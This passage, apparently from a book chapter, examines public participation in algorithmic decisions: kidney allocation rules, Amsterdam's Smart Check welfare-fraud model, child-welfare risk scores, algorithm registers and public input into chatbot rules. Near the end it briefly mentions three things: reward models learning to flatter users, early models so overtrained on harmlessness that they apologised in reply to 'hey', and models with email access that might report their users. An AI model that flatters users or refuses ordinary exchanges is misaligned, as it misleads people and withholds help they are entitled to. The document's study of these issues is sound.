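In July 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, told OPTN to pause new work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with allocation "out of sequence", in which organisations offer organs in a different order from the official list. One committee member was disappointed and thought both kinds of work could continue, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025).

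HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says a working group had drafted three proposals, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys. HRSA and the OPTN board were still reviewing them in January 2026. Lungs, by contrast, already have a continuous score, and HRSA reported in 2026 that emergency changes to it had taken effect.

The pause may frustrate people who spent years on the weights, but HRSA had a serious reason for it. A negotiated ranking does little for patients if organisations often skip the people at the top. Participants in the 2022 exercise were asked how to rank candidates but not when organisations could acceptably depart from the ranking, and for some patients those exceptions may matter more than the ranking itself.

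### One person, two sets of priorities

All these methods assume that people have priorities that the right question can measure. The food study found that the form of the question can affect the answer. When one employee of 412 Food Rescue chose between pairs of recipients, she thought about real deliveries and put travel time first. When she wrote rules, she put more weight on poverty and income. Lee and colleagues report that she chose the model based on her pairwise choices because she considered travel time and the last donation most important in practice.

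Her model carried about 15% of the vote, so a study that used only written rules could have sent some of the food elsewhere. Neither set of answers is obviously mistaken. She wrote rules for what she thought the charity should aim for, but when choosing between options she took account of what it could manage. Other participants said that pairwise questions felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, while writing rules felt "robotic". Experiments on the stability of moral preferences suggest that a person may also answer the same question differently on another day.

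Something similar happened in OPTN's kidney committee. Blood type O patients can normally receive only type O kidneys, so the rules generally reserve those kidneys for them. Members tried a small AHP exercise about blood types, and the chair observed that their answers seemed to conflict with this rule. After discussing the rule, they decided to keep it for the simulations. Members had found the exercise difficult and were unsure what kind of kidney each question involved, so the decision they reached after discussion was probably more reliable than their first answers. If the committee had put those answers straight into a formula, it would have adopted a policy that its members rejected once they discussed it.

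### Preferences that go in a circle

Even if everyone's priorities are clear and stable, a group may not have a consistent ranking. Suppose three equally large subgroups each rank an urgent candidate, a candidate likely to live a long time with the kidney, and one who has waited ten years.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Urgent | Long-lived | Long-waiting |
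| Donor families | Long-lived | Long-waiting | Urgent |
| Patients | Long-waiting | Urgent | Long-lived |

Doctors and patients prefer the most urgent candidate to the one expected to live longest. Doctors and donor families prefer the one expected to live longest to the one who has waited longest. But donor families and patients prefer the one who has waited longest to the most urgent. Whichever candidate gets the kidney, two of the three groups would have preferred the same other candidate. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described such cycles, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

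The Borda rule gives all three candidates the same score because each comes first, second and third once. Unequal voting shares would break the tie. If doctors had 46% of the vote and the other groups 27% each, the urgent candidate would win with 1.19 points, against 1.00 for the long-lived candidate and 0.81 for the long-waiting one. This result comes from the decision to give doctors more votes and doesn't show that the groups agree. A committee that publishes the winner should also publish the cycle.

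Averaging AHP weights always produces a ranking, because candidates can be ordered by their points. It avoids cycles by assuming that people's numbers are comparable. If one participant uses 9 for a strong preference and another uses 5 for an equally strong one, the first has more influence on the average.

### Values with no common scale

Some people may not be able to put their values on a common scale. In the 2022 exercise, participants had to compare helping children with helping people who need a kidney after a liver transplant. One wrote, "There really isn't a comparison between these two." Larkin lists this comment under "Equal", although saying that two things can't be compared is different from saying that they matter equally.

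Philosophers call such values incommensurable, and test for them with a small improvement. A committee member might be unable to decide between a child and a former living donor. If their claims were exactly equal, a slightly better prospect for the child, such as one more month of expected life, would decide the matter in her favour. Many people would still be torn, because the extra month doesn't help them weigh the different grounds for each claim. The child's claim depends on what the kidney would do for her, while the donor's also depends on a past sacrifice and perhaps a promise.

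One reply is that somebody must get the kidney, so any decision trades these values off against each other, whether or not people admit it. This is a strong argument for being open about trade-offs, particularly since refusing to choose could waste the organ. But it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the best policy. A committee could draw lots between claims it cannot rank, or handle rare emergencies separately. Several participants in the kidney exercise proposed an exception process for patients who could no longer have dialysis.

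Weights work better when people already accept some trade-off between the considerations. Most of us can say roughly how much further a volunteer should drive to reach a needier pantry, but it is harder to say how many years of waiting equal one broken promise. People who give a number for the second question may do so more because the form requires one than because they have a considered view.

### Options fixed in advance

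Pairwise choices also prevent people from rejecting both options. Robertson and Salehi argue in *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* that participation based on individual preferences may even hold back social justice. Their example is an algorithm that assigns students to schools. Parents who rank five schools can influence which one their child attends, but they can't use the ranking to ask for a sixth good school. Robertson and Salehi regard preferences as a useful signal but want forms of democratic participation that let people express more.

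The comments on the kidney exercise support this. One person, asked to choose between a nearby patient and a needier one far away, wrote that OPTN should fix the transport instead. Another wanted more effort to find living donors, which would leave fewer patients competing for each kidney. Neither suggestion can become a weight, and an analyst who looked only at the scores would have mistaken an objection to the logistics or the shortage for a preference about distance.

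Someone still has to decide who gets today's kidney, so these proposals can't replace a ranking. But even that decision had more options than participants were given. Asked whether a former donor or a medically urgent patient should come first, one participant suggested offering the kidney to the donor and asking whether they would wait for the next one. The participant thought that someone who had already donated a kidney would probably agree.

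## Public review of screening systems: welfare and child protection

People who review a proposed screening system can question whether it should exist as well as how it should work. A city, for example, does not have to score everyone who applies for welfare. It can leave the first check to caseworkers, pick applications at random for investigation or investigate fewer people. Kidney patients who rejected one ranking, by contrast, still needed another, because a donated kidney has to go to somebody.

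How officials set up a review determines what it can achieve. They choose whether reviewers see the model's inputs and error rates or only a description of its purpose, and whether reviewers may question the goal or only the details. Officials may have to answer objections in public or may not have to respond at all. Reviewers can rarely stop a project. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for checking welfare applications is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model and ran the journalists' tests on city data.

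### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit, and payments may stall in the meantime. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

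In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, officials hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and that a larger share of its flags would be correct. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

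The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Dutch social security rules treat every failure to report required information as fraud, but the city wanted to separate deliberate abuse from honest mistakes, according to a draft letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*. A model can't learn that distinction unless its training labels record it.

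Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checks the flag, a second investigates and a third decides on the benefit. Nobody would lose a benefit because of the score alone, but it could start an investigation.

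### What the Participation Council objected to

The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the algorithm. The Participation Council, which advised the city on work and income, did not approve it. The Council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, staff showed the Council the algorithm's purpose, its data and variables, an analysis of bias and the likely effect on caseworkers' routines. Members questioned the staff, deliberated among themselves and gave formal advice, which the city was free to reject.

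"We distrusted it from the start", said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. In March 2022, after three meetings, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

One of the Council's objections was that the model discriminated by treating a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. In response, the developers reduced the number of variables, removing age and others that might introduce bias.

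The Council's other objections would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so members considered it disproportionate to process every applicant's data to find them. They also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. If 1,000 people applied and 30 committed fraud, a perfect model would flag only those 30, but it would still have scored the other 970. It would do excellently on every measure of accuracy and fairness the city used without resolving the applicants' complaint about privacy.

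Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Its members had reason to be wary, because an earlier algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Bias tests and corrections

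The city ran its first working model in May 2022, two months after the Council's advice. The model scored applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
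| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the second, an example of the conflict between fairness measures described earlier. The city chose to equalise the third, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations.

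The consequences of this choice are not clear from the measure's name. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would pass the city's test. But a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the model would wrongly flag 35% of those applicants, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate. An applicant who had filled in every form correctly might well prefer the fourth measure.

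By the city's own measure, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. In response, the team reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to applications worth investigating from people with Western nationalities and to applications not worth investigating from people with non-Western nationalities, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and faulty applications.

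After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong, and that full-time parents' disadvantage in false positive rates also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that this would be harder to detect in smaller groups.

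### The pilot's results

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows which group each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

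Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. A gap that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The city's evaluators said they could not determine whether the model discriminated.

Accounts differ on whether the model worked. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which makes its account easier to check.

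The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the training applications were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the training data were evenly split and 7% of real applications deserve investigation. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. The odds for a typical real application are only 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. By the threshold rule given earlier, the city would have been treating a wrongful investigation as about a tenth as bad as missing a warranted one, although it had built the system partly to spare people wrongful investigations. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new bias.

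### Which objection ended the project

The main dates are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Staff first present Smart Check to the Participation Council |
| March 2022 | The Participation Council advises the city to stop |
| May 2022 | The first model shows bias against migrants and men |
| Spring and summer 2023 | The pilot takes place |
| November 2023 | The city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stops the project |
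| 24 January 2024 | The city council abolishes the Participation Council |
| 17 April 2024 | The city council confirms the end of Smart Check |

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while its register entry lists April to July. Lighthouse Reports says the model checked every incoming application from June to August. That start date may be later because the pilot began with a limited set of applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the end of the project in autumn 2024, but Groot Wassink had announced the end in the city council chamber almost a year earlier.

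Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project therefore ended because of the model's errors, although the city had faced the objection to screening applicants this way for twenty months while it built, corrected and launched the system. De Koning and others wanted another year to improve the system, and would have had a good chance of getting it if the pilot had shown no bias.

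The two kinds of objection are harder to separate if a city demands certainty. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can only really be established after it has happened. Neither a model nor a caseworker could meet Groot Wassink's condition if he applied it strictly. In early November 2023, De Zwart had combined both objections when he advised the city to stop. He argued that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk.

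The Participation Council no longer existed when the city council cast its final vote. In its decision to abolish it, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The city said it would consult organisations representing welfare recipients while it prepared a new arrangement. The decision does not mention Smart Check.

### The officials' case and the critics' answer

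Until 2007, Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant, which was intrusive and took a great deal of staff time. To investigate fewer people, the city has to choose them somehow, and its own analysis found that its caseworkers' choices were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called its cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process". The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?"

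According to the draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, a second person checks every caseworker's decision on an application, and staff do not ask about religion or origin. But these safeguards do not replace measuring caseworkers' errors by group, which the city did only because it was building a model. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

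Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated, as she said her group had always argued, but she did not think this justified the algorithm. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with burdensome paperwork, officials' distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, feared that staff would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

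Chen's question is a good reply to the objection about errors, since it makes little sense to reject a model for a bias that caseworkers share. It is a weaker reply to the objection about screening, because a caseworker who asks about a missing bank statement is responding to something in that application, while Smart Check also scored people on facts such as previous benefits, which are not in themselves evidence of a mistake. An applicant could reasonably object to this even if the model were more accurate than the caseworker.

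Random selection would avoid both profiling and personal bias, but most of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 100 random investigations would find about three cases of fraud, and the other 97 would be wrongful. A city that chose investigations at random would have to decide how many extra wrongful investigations to accept for the sake of equal treatment.

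### Asking families about risk scores

American child protection agencies receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score calculated from government records, including those on earlier child welfare cases, crime and public assistance. Errors can bring investigators into a family's home for no reason (a false positive) or leave a child in danger (a false negative).

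Brown and colleagues (2019) studied affected communities' views by holding workshops with a child welfare agency that was developing a risk model. Staff and community members discussed scenarios about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, emphasise that participants disliked such models because of concerns about the wider system. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, report that families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses, though they worried about bias and wanted a person to stay involved. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can find a tool useful and still distrust the agency that would run it.

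Cheng and colleagues asked what would make such a model fair. They interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. Participants examined synthetic cases based on Allegheny County's data, compared them in pairs and looked at error rates for different groups. They also considered three rules for each of five characteristics: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender.

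| Rule | What it requires | Support across all 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | The same false positive and false negative rates in each group | 67% |
| Statistical parity | The same share of each group marked as high risk | 43% |
| Unawareness | No use of the characteristic in predictions | 42% |

The last two differ by a single answer. Even support for equalised odds was qualified, since many participants would accept unequal accuracy between groups rather than lower the model's overall accuracy. Participants rarely all agreed on whether two particular children should get the same prediction.

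Participants' reasons were more informative than the percentages. One parent wanted the model to ignore race because using it would allow systemic racism. A student wanted the model to give people of colour priority because fair systems should reach those who need help. The parent treated a high score as a burden, while the student treated it as a benefit. A formula can equalise how often each group gets a high score, but whether that score helps or harms a family depends on what the agency does next.

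Cheng and colleagues saw no difference between parents and social workers in their pattern of answers. This is weak evidence of agreement because the study included only four parents. The researchers recruited these parents through social media and parent groups, and did not select them for having been investigated by an agency.

### When participants question prediction itself

Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether these models should exist. Their seven online workshops had 35 participants, including 14 parents who had been through the system and 20 people who had worked or trained in child welfare, with some belonging to both groups. The researchers spent ten minutes explaining how the models work, then asked about an ideal system for protecting children, the models' pros and cons, and what participants would change. Two workshops were for affected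 parents only, so they could speak without caseworkers present.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Many expected the models to increase surveillance of poor, Black and Latino families without increasing support for them. A few participants disagreed, including one who worked in licensing and thought that models with the right data could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms got under way.

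Some participants interpreted the data differently from the models' developers. A risk model may treat six earlier cases as evidence that a family is dangerous. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had also been in foster care, read them as "6 times where we weren't helpful to a family". On this view, the records measure the agency's failures. Participants suggested using them to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and foster homes instead of families. That would change whom the system evaluates, which is a bigger change than replacing one target variable with another.

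Participants were more open to models that would direct childcare, housing or money to families. But some feared that even these models would bring more families to the agency's attention, since "people can't ask for help without a report". An administrator thought that calling families "high need" instead of "high risk" might make them more comfortable, but other participants did not want a model to label families at all. Several alternatives needed no model, such as giving money directly to families, improving caseworkers' training and conditions, or abolishing the child welfare system.

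These findings show which objections people with experience of child protection raise, but not how common those objections are. The researchers recruited about a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents. They excluded children and reached few people who had grown up in foster care. People whom an agency failed to protect as children might worry more about missed abuse than about unnecessary investigations.

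### Explaining a model with comic strips

Reviewers need to understand a system before they can question its purpose, and a nontechnical introduction works better than a lecture on machine learning. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used comic strips to show unhoused people and frontline workers how an AI system for homeless services was developed. The researchers divided its development into separate choices, beginning with what the system is supposed to do, so that people could comment on each one and suggest alternatives.

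Of these choices, the first is usually the hardest for the people affected to influence. Someone with no technical training can understand a strip in which officials decide whom housing is for, and can say that the officials chose wrongly. If the same person saw only the finished scores, they could dispute their own place in the queue but might never learn that the officials had considered other aims. One risk of the format is that whoever draws the strips decides which moments look like choices.

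### Refusal as a result

People who reject a system outright can still show that the dispute is about whether to build it, which no change to the model will settle. The parents and teachers in St Paul who blocked the plan to predict delinquency, described earlier, achieved more by organising than the Participation Council did through formal advice.

Consultation can work against the people consulted if rejecting the system isn't an option. One participant in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues, a psychologist and attorney, suspected that the models' inventors were behind the study and wanted to learn people's objections in order to resist them. The researchers had no such connection, but the suspicion makes sense, because an agency that asks only which variables to remove can remove them and then announce that it has consulted the community.

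There are also good reasons not to give every panel a veto. Fifteen people could not represent all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, let alone the taxpayers who fund the benefits. Refusing a new system also leaves in place the old one and whatever harm it does. A reasonable compromise would be to ask, before developing a system, whether it should exist, and to require elected representatives to approve it and answer the panel's objections publicly. In Amsterdam, however, city councillor Elisabeth IJmker learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after staff had worked on it for years. She felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

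### Algorithm registers

A panel like Amsterdam's depends on officials to tell it that a system exists. Public algorithm registers, in which governments list the algorithms they use, are meant to tell everyone. Bits of Freedom (2025), the digital rights organisation that de Zwart once led, warns that algorithms carry considerable risks when the data are poor or are processed without a legal basis. Outsiders can't check for either problem until they know which data a system uses.

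Smart Check's entry shows that a register can be useful but incomplete. It lists the system's purpose, data and human checks, but omits the threshold of 0.56, the chosen definition of fairness and the results of the pilot. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink stopped the project. It marks the algorithm as out of use but does not explain why the city abandoned it, and it still lists more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among the algorithm's advantages.

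*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* tested how well a register supports outside review. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people: four municipal staff, two from ombudsmen's offices, which handle residents' complaints, and two from civil society organisations. They examined an unnamed Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Six of the eight then marked up a diagram of the system, adding information missing from the register.

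The civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the entry, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They asked who had taken part in the risk assessments and whether the assessments still applied to the current software. The entry recorded that the city had carried out the assessments but did not include their findings. De Troya and colleagues obtained one assessment and found that the city did not track Avola's error rates, so even an outside reviewer who read the full assessment could not have learned how often the tool wrongly advised against a benefit.

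One ombudsman staff member thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and that what mattered was how a decision affected the resident. No residents took part in the study. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because people often need legal or technical help to contest a decision, even when they can tell on their own that something is wrong. That is a sensible way to examine a register, but an ombudsman usually hears about a system only after someone has complained. The Participation Council could object to Smart Check before it scored any live applications.

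## Public deliberation on rules for language models

Unlike the single-purpose systems described in algorithm registers, such as those that check welfare applications, chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers therefore need rules that cover requests nobody listed in advance. Those rules have come mostly from company staff and from people paid to compare answers. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have also experimented with asking members of the public what the rules should be.

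### How "helpful" and "harmless" become one score

Developers commonly say they want a model to be helpful and harmless, but they need a measurable objective to train it. To get one, they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, which makes the reward its objective.

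The people choosing largely decide what the two words mean. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, quote Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022 that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, where r is an answer's reward:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

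Suppose someone locked out of their flat asks how to pick the lock. Answer A explains how, and answer B refuses and suggests a locksmith. If 70% of raters choose A, the formula matches that share when A's reward is about 0.85 higher than B's, since ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The reward model learns the same gap in reward between A and B whether every rater is torn and would choose A seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B. The first case is a value tension, while the second may be a group conflict. The gap also doesn't show whether the 30% were mildly uneasy or horrified, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as the Borda rule.

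Training then tends to enlarge the majority's share. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best case for the objective, the odds of giving A instead of B become:

New odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.2, the new odds are about 69 to 1, so an answer that 70% of raters preferred appears about 99% of the time. With β at 1, it would appear 70% of the time. Engineers normally choose β for technical reasons, but it also determines how often the chatbot gives the answer the minority preferred.

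Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models learn from millions of judgements and can pick up unintended biases, including a tendency to flatter the user. As with comment labels, collecting more judgements from the same mix of people would not recover the minority's view.

### Who disagrees: the PRISM data

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links each rating to the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. In some conversations, they had to raise a subject that involved their values or that people in their community disagreed about.

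Participants raised different subjects. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people in almost every other region. The models' rankings also depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. A company that collects ratings mainly from Americans would therefore overrepresent American opinions and probably also the subjects Americans argue about.

Letting people choose their own subjects makes the conversations more realistic but the disagreements harder to interpret. If a Kenyan gives a high rating to an answer about elections and an American gives a low rating to one about abortion, they may disagree about what a good answer is, or they may have received answers of different quality. Finding out which requires many people to judge the same thing.

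### Opinion mapping with Polis

On Polis, an open-source platform that governments and others have used for public consultations, participants agree, disagree or pass on the same short statements, and can add statements for others to vote on. Software then places each person on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. A clustering algorithm divides the map into groups of people who voted alike, so participants don't have to state their party or religion.

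Polis can rank statements by what it calls group-aware consensus. The score for a statement is the share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

Score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

Suppose 100 people fall into one group of 80 and another of 20.

| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
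| Statement A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Statement B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, since only 26 people don't support it and 40 don't support Statement B. Statement B still ranks higher on Polis because neither group is strongly against it. If no one in a group agrees with a statement, it scores zero, however popular it is in other groups. Passing on a statement because it is vague lowers its score as much as objecting to it.

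The protection for minorities depends on the clustering. If five people in the group of 80 reject a statement that the other 75 accept, the group's agreement is still 94%. Those five might be the only disabled participants, and the statement might be about disability, but they have no group of their own because they voted like the other 75 on most other statements. A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as the software finds more groups, because a statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

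### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran the project together. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model selects which of two answers to a request better fits a principle, and these selections replace human judgements about harm. The training data for helpfulness still comes from human choices.

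The 1,002 participants were American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who hadn't read or talked about generative AI, because participants in pilot studies had often been confused. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant, leaving 275.

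Some of the statements the researchers removed raised real disputes. They excluded the statement that AI should report illegal activity because changing the constitution could not make the model do it. That was a sensible reason for a chatbot that could only write replies. But a model that can send emails could report its user, so people now have to decide whether it should.

The software found two opinion groups. The median score across the 275 statements was 0.70, and the votes on most of them were lopsided. The researchers counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if slightly more than 85% of each group agrees. They matched the length to reduce the risk of training problems, and say there was no true reference point for the cut-off. If Anthropic's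 constitution had been twice as long, the public one would have included more disputed statements.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

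### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Reliance on social stereotypes | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

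The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings come from people who compared the models' answers. They use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. Either way, a gap this small matters little. The reduction in stereotyping is better established, though Anthropic calls it small too.

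None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, and Huang and colleagues give only examples of it doing so. In one, the model with the public constitution was asked whether the moon landing was faked and explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Both models also learned from the same set of requests. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, because some public principles may have been irrelevant to those requests. For example, a principle about disability can't have much effect if few requests involve disability.

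Anthropic's engineers also had to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Early versions of both models were trained so heavily toward harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. Participants had voted on the principles but not on this weight, which Anthropic says mattered much more than it expected.

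### The conflicts that agreement left out

Two of the statements that failed to win agreement across the groups directly opposed each other. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. The process revealed this conflict between groups, with both values already named, but neither statement went into the constitution.

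Leaving the two statements out does not make the model neutral between them. A user may ask whether to report a neighbour who breaks a lockdown rule, and the model will have to answer somehow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left it to the model to trade off conflicting principles. Nobody trained a separate model on each statement, so it is unclear how often the answers would have differed.

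Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict in particular cases. Under the public constitution, a model should give information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and choose the response that least endorses misinformation or expands on conspiracy theories. Most people would agree with both principles in general, but when someone asks about vaccines, some will want the answer to include claims that others consider misinformation. High agreement on principles is therefore weak evidence of agreement about answers. Huang and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that future participants judge particular cases.

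In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution, which its staff wrote after seeking comments from outside experts. The earlier public constitution remains the company's best-documented attempt to take principles from a vote.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI began its public efforts with grants for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of staff and outside experts selected ten teams. The company later ran its own studies to collect opinions on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

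OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge cases instead of principles, as Huang and colleagues had suggested. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Because participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the document, then compared the two sets of rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

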